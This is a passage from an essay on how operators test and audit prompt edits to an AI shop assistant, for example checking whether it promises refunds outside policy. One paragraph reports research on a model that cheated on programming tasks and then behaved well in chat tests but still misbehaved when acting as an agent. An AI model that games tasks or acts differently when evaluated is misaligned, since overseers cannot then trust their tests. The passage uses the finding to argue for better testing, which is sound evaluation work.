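The audit therefore cast doubt on a favourable test result, which is a good reason to run audits. But it checked for a known kind of problem, so it doesn't show how often audits find failures nobody had imagined. An auditor also needs some idea of what is concerning. One that doesn't know the shop's returns policy might see nothing wrong with a friendly promise of a refund on day 40. Spotlight's lists of changed words could complement such an audit.

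Tests and audits can miss problems if the system behaves differently in use. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in programming tasks. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. An operator whose assistant can issue refunds should therefore test it with the refund tool connected, in a safe copy of the shop's software, and not just ask it what it would do.

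### Do operators learn from test results?

A good test of an edit removes the need to predict its effects. If the test shows that "Keep replies brief and friendly" increases refund promises, the employee can withdraw the instruction without knowing why. But the employee still needs a mental model of the system to choose the test cases for this edit and the next one.

Test results could improve that mental model, since they provide feedback that ordinary chatbot use lacks. Chen and colleagues found encouraging evidence, but it concerns AI forecasters rather than people. When they trained an open model on the outcomes of earlier fine-tuning runs, its AUROC rose from 0.553 to 0.682. Their four-signal forecaster kept improving until it had seen roughly 1,000 outcomes, far more than the shop's employee will see. People may need fewer examples, or they may learn the wrong lesson from a few noisy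 ones.

Learning also depends on knowing what caused a result. Van der Maden and colleagues found that practitioners often collected evaluation data but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the system that retrieves documents. That leaves them unsure which of their beliefs to correct. Changing one thing at a time would help, and so would rerunning the test with single lines removed from the prompt, as Anthropic's engineers did.

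Passing a test can make an operator's mental model less accurate. Weeks of favourable results gave Anthropic's staff more reason to believe that the length limit was harmless. A company that recorded its staff's predictions before each change could see whether those predictions became more accurate as test results accumulated. The shop's employee could do the same in a spreadsheet with one row per edit.
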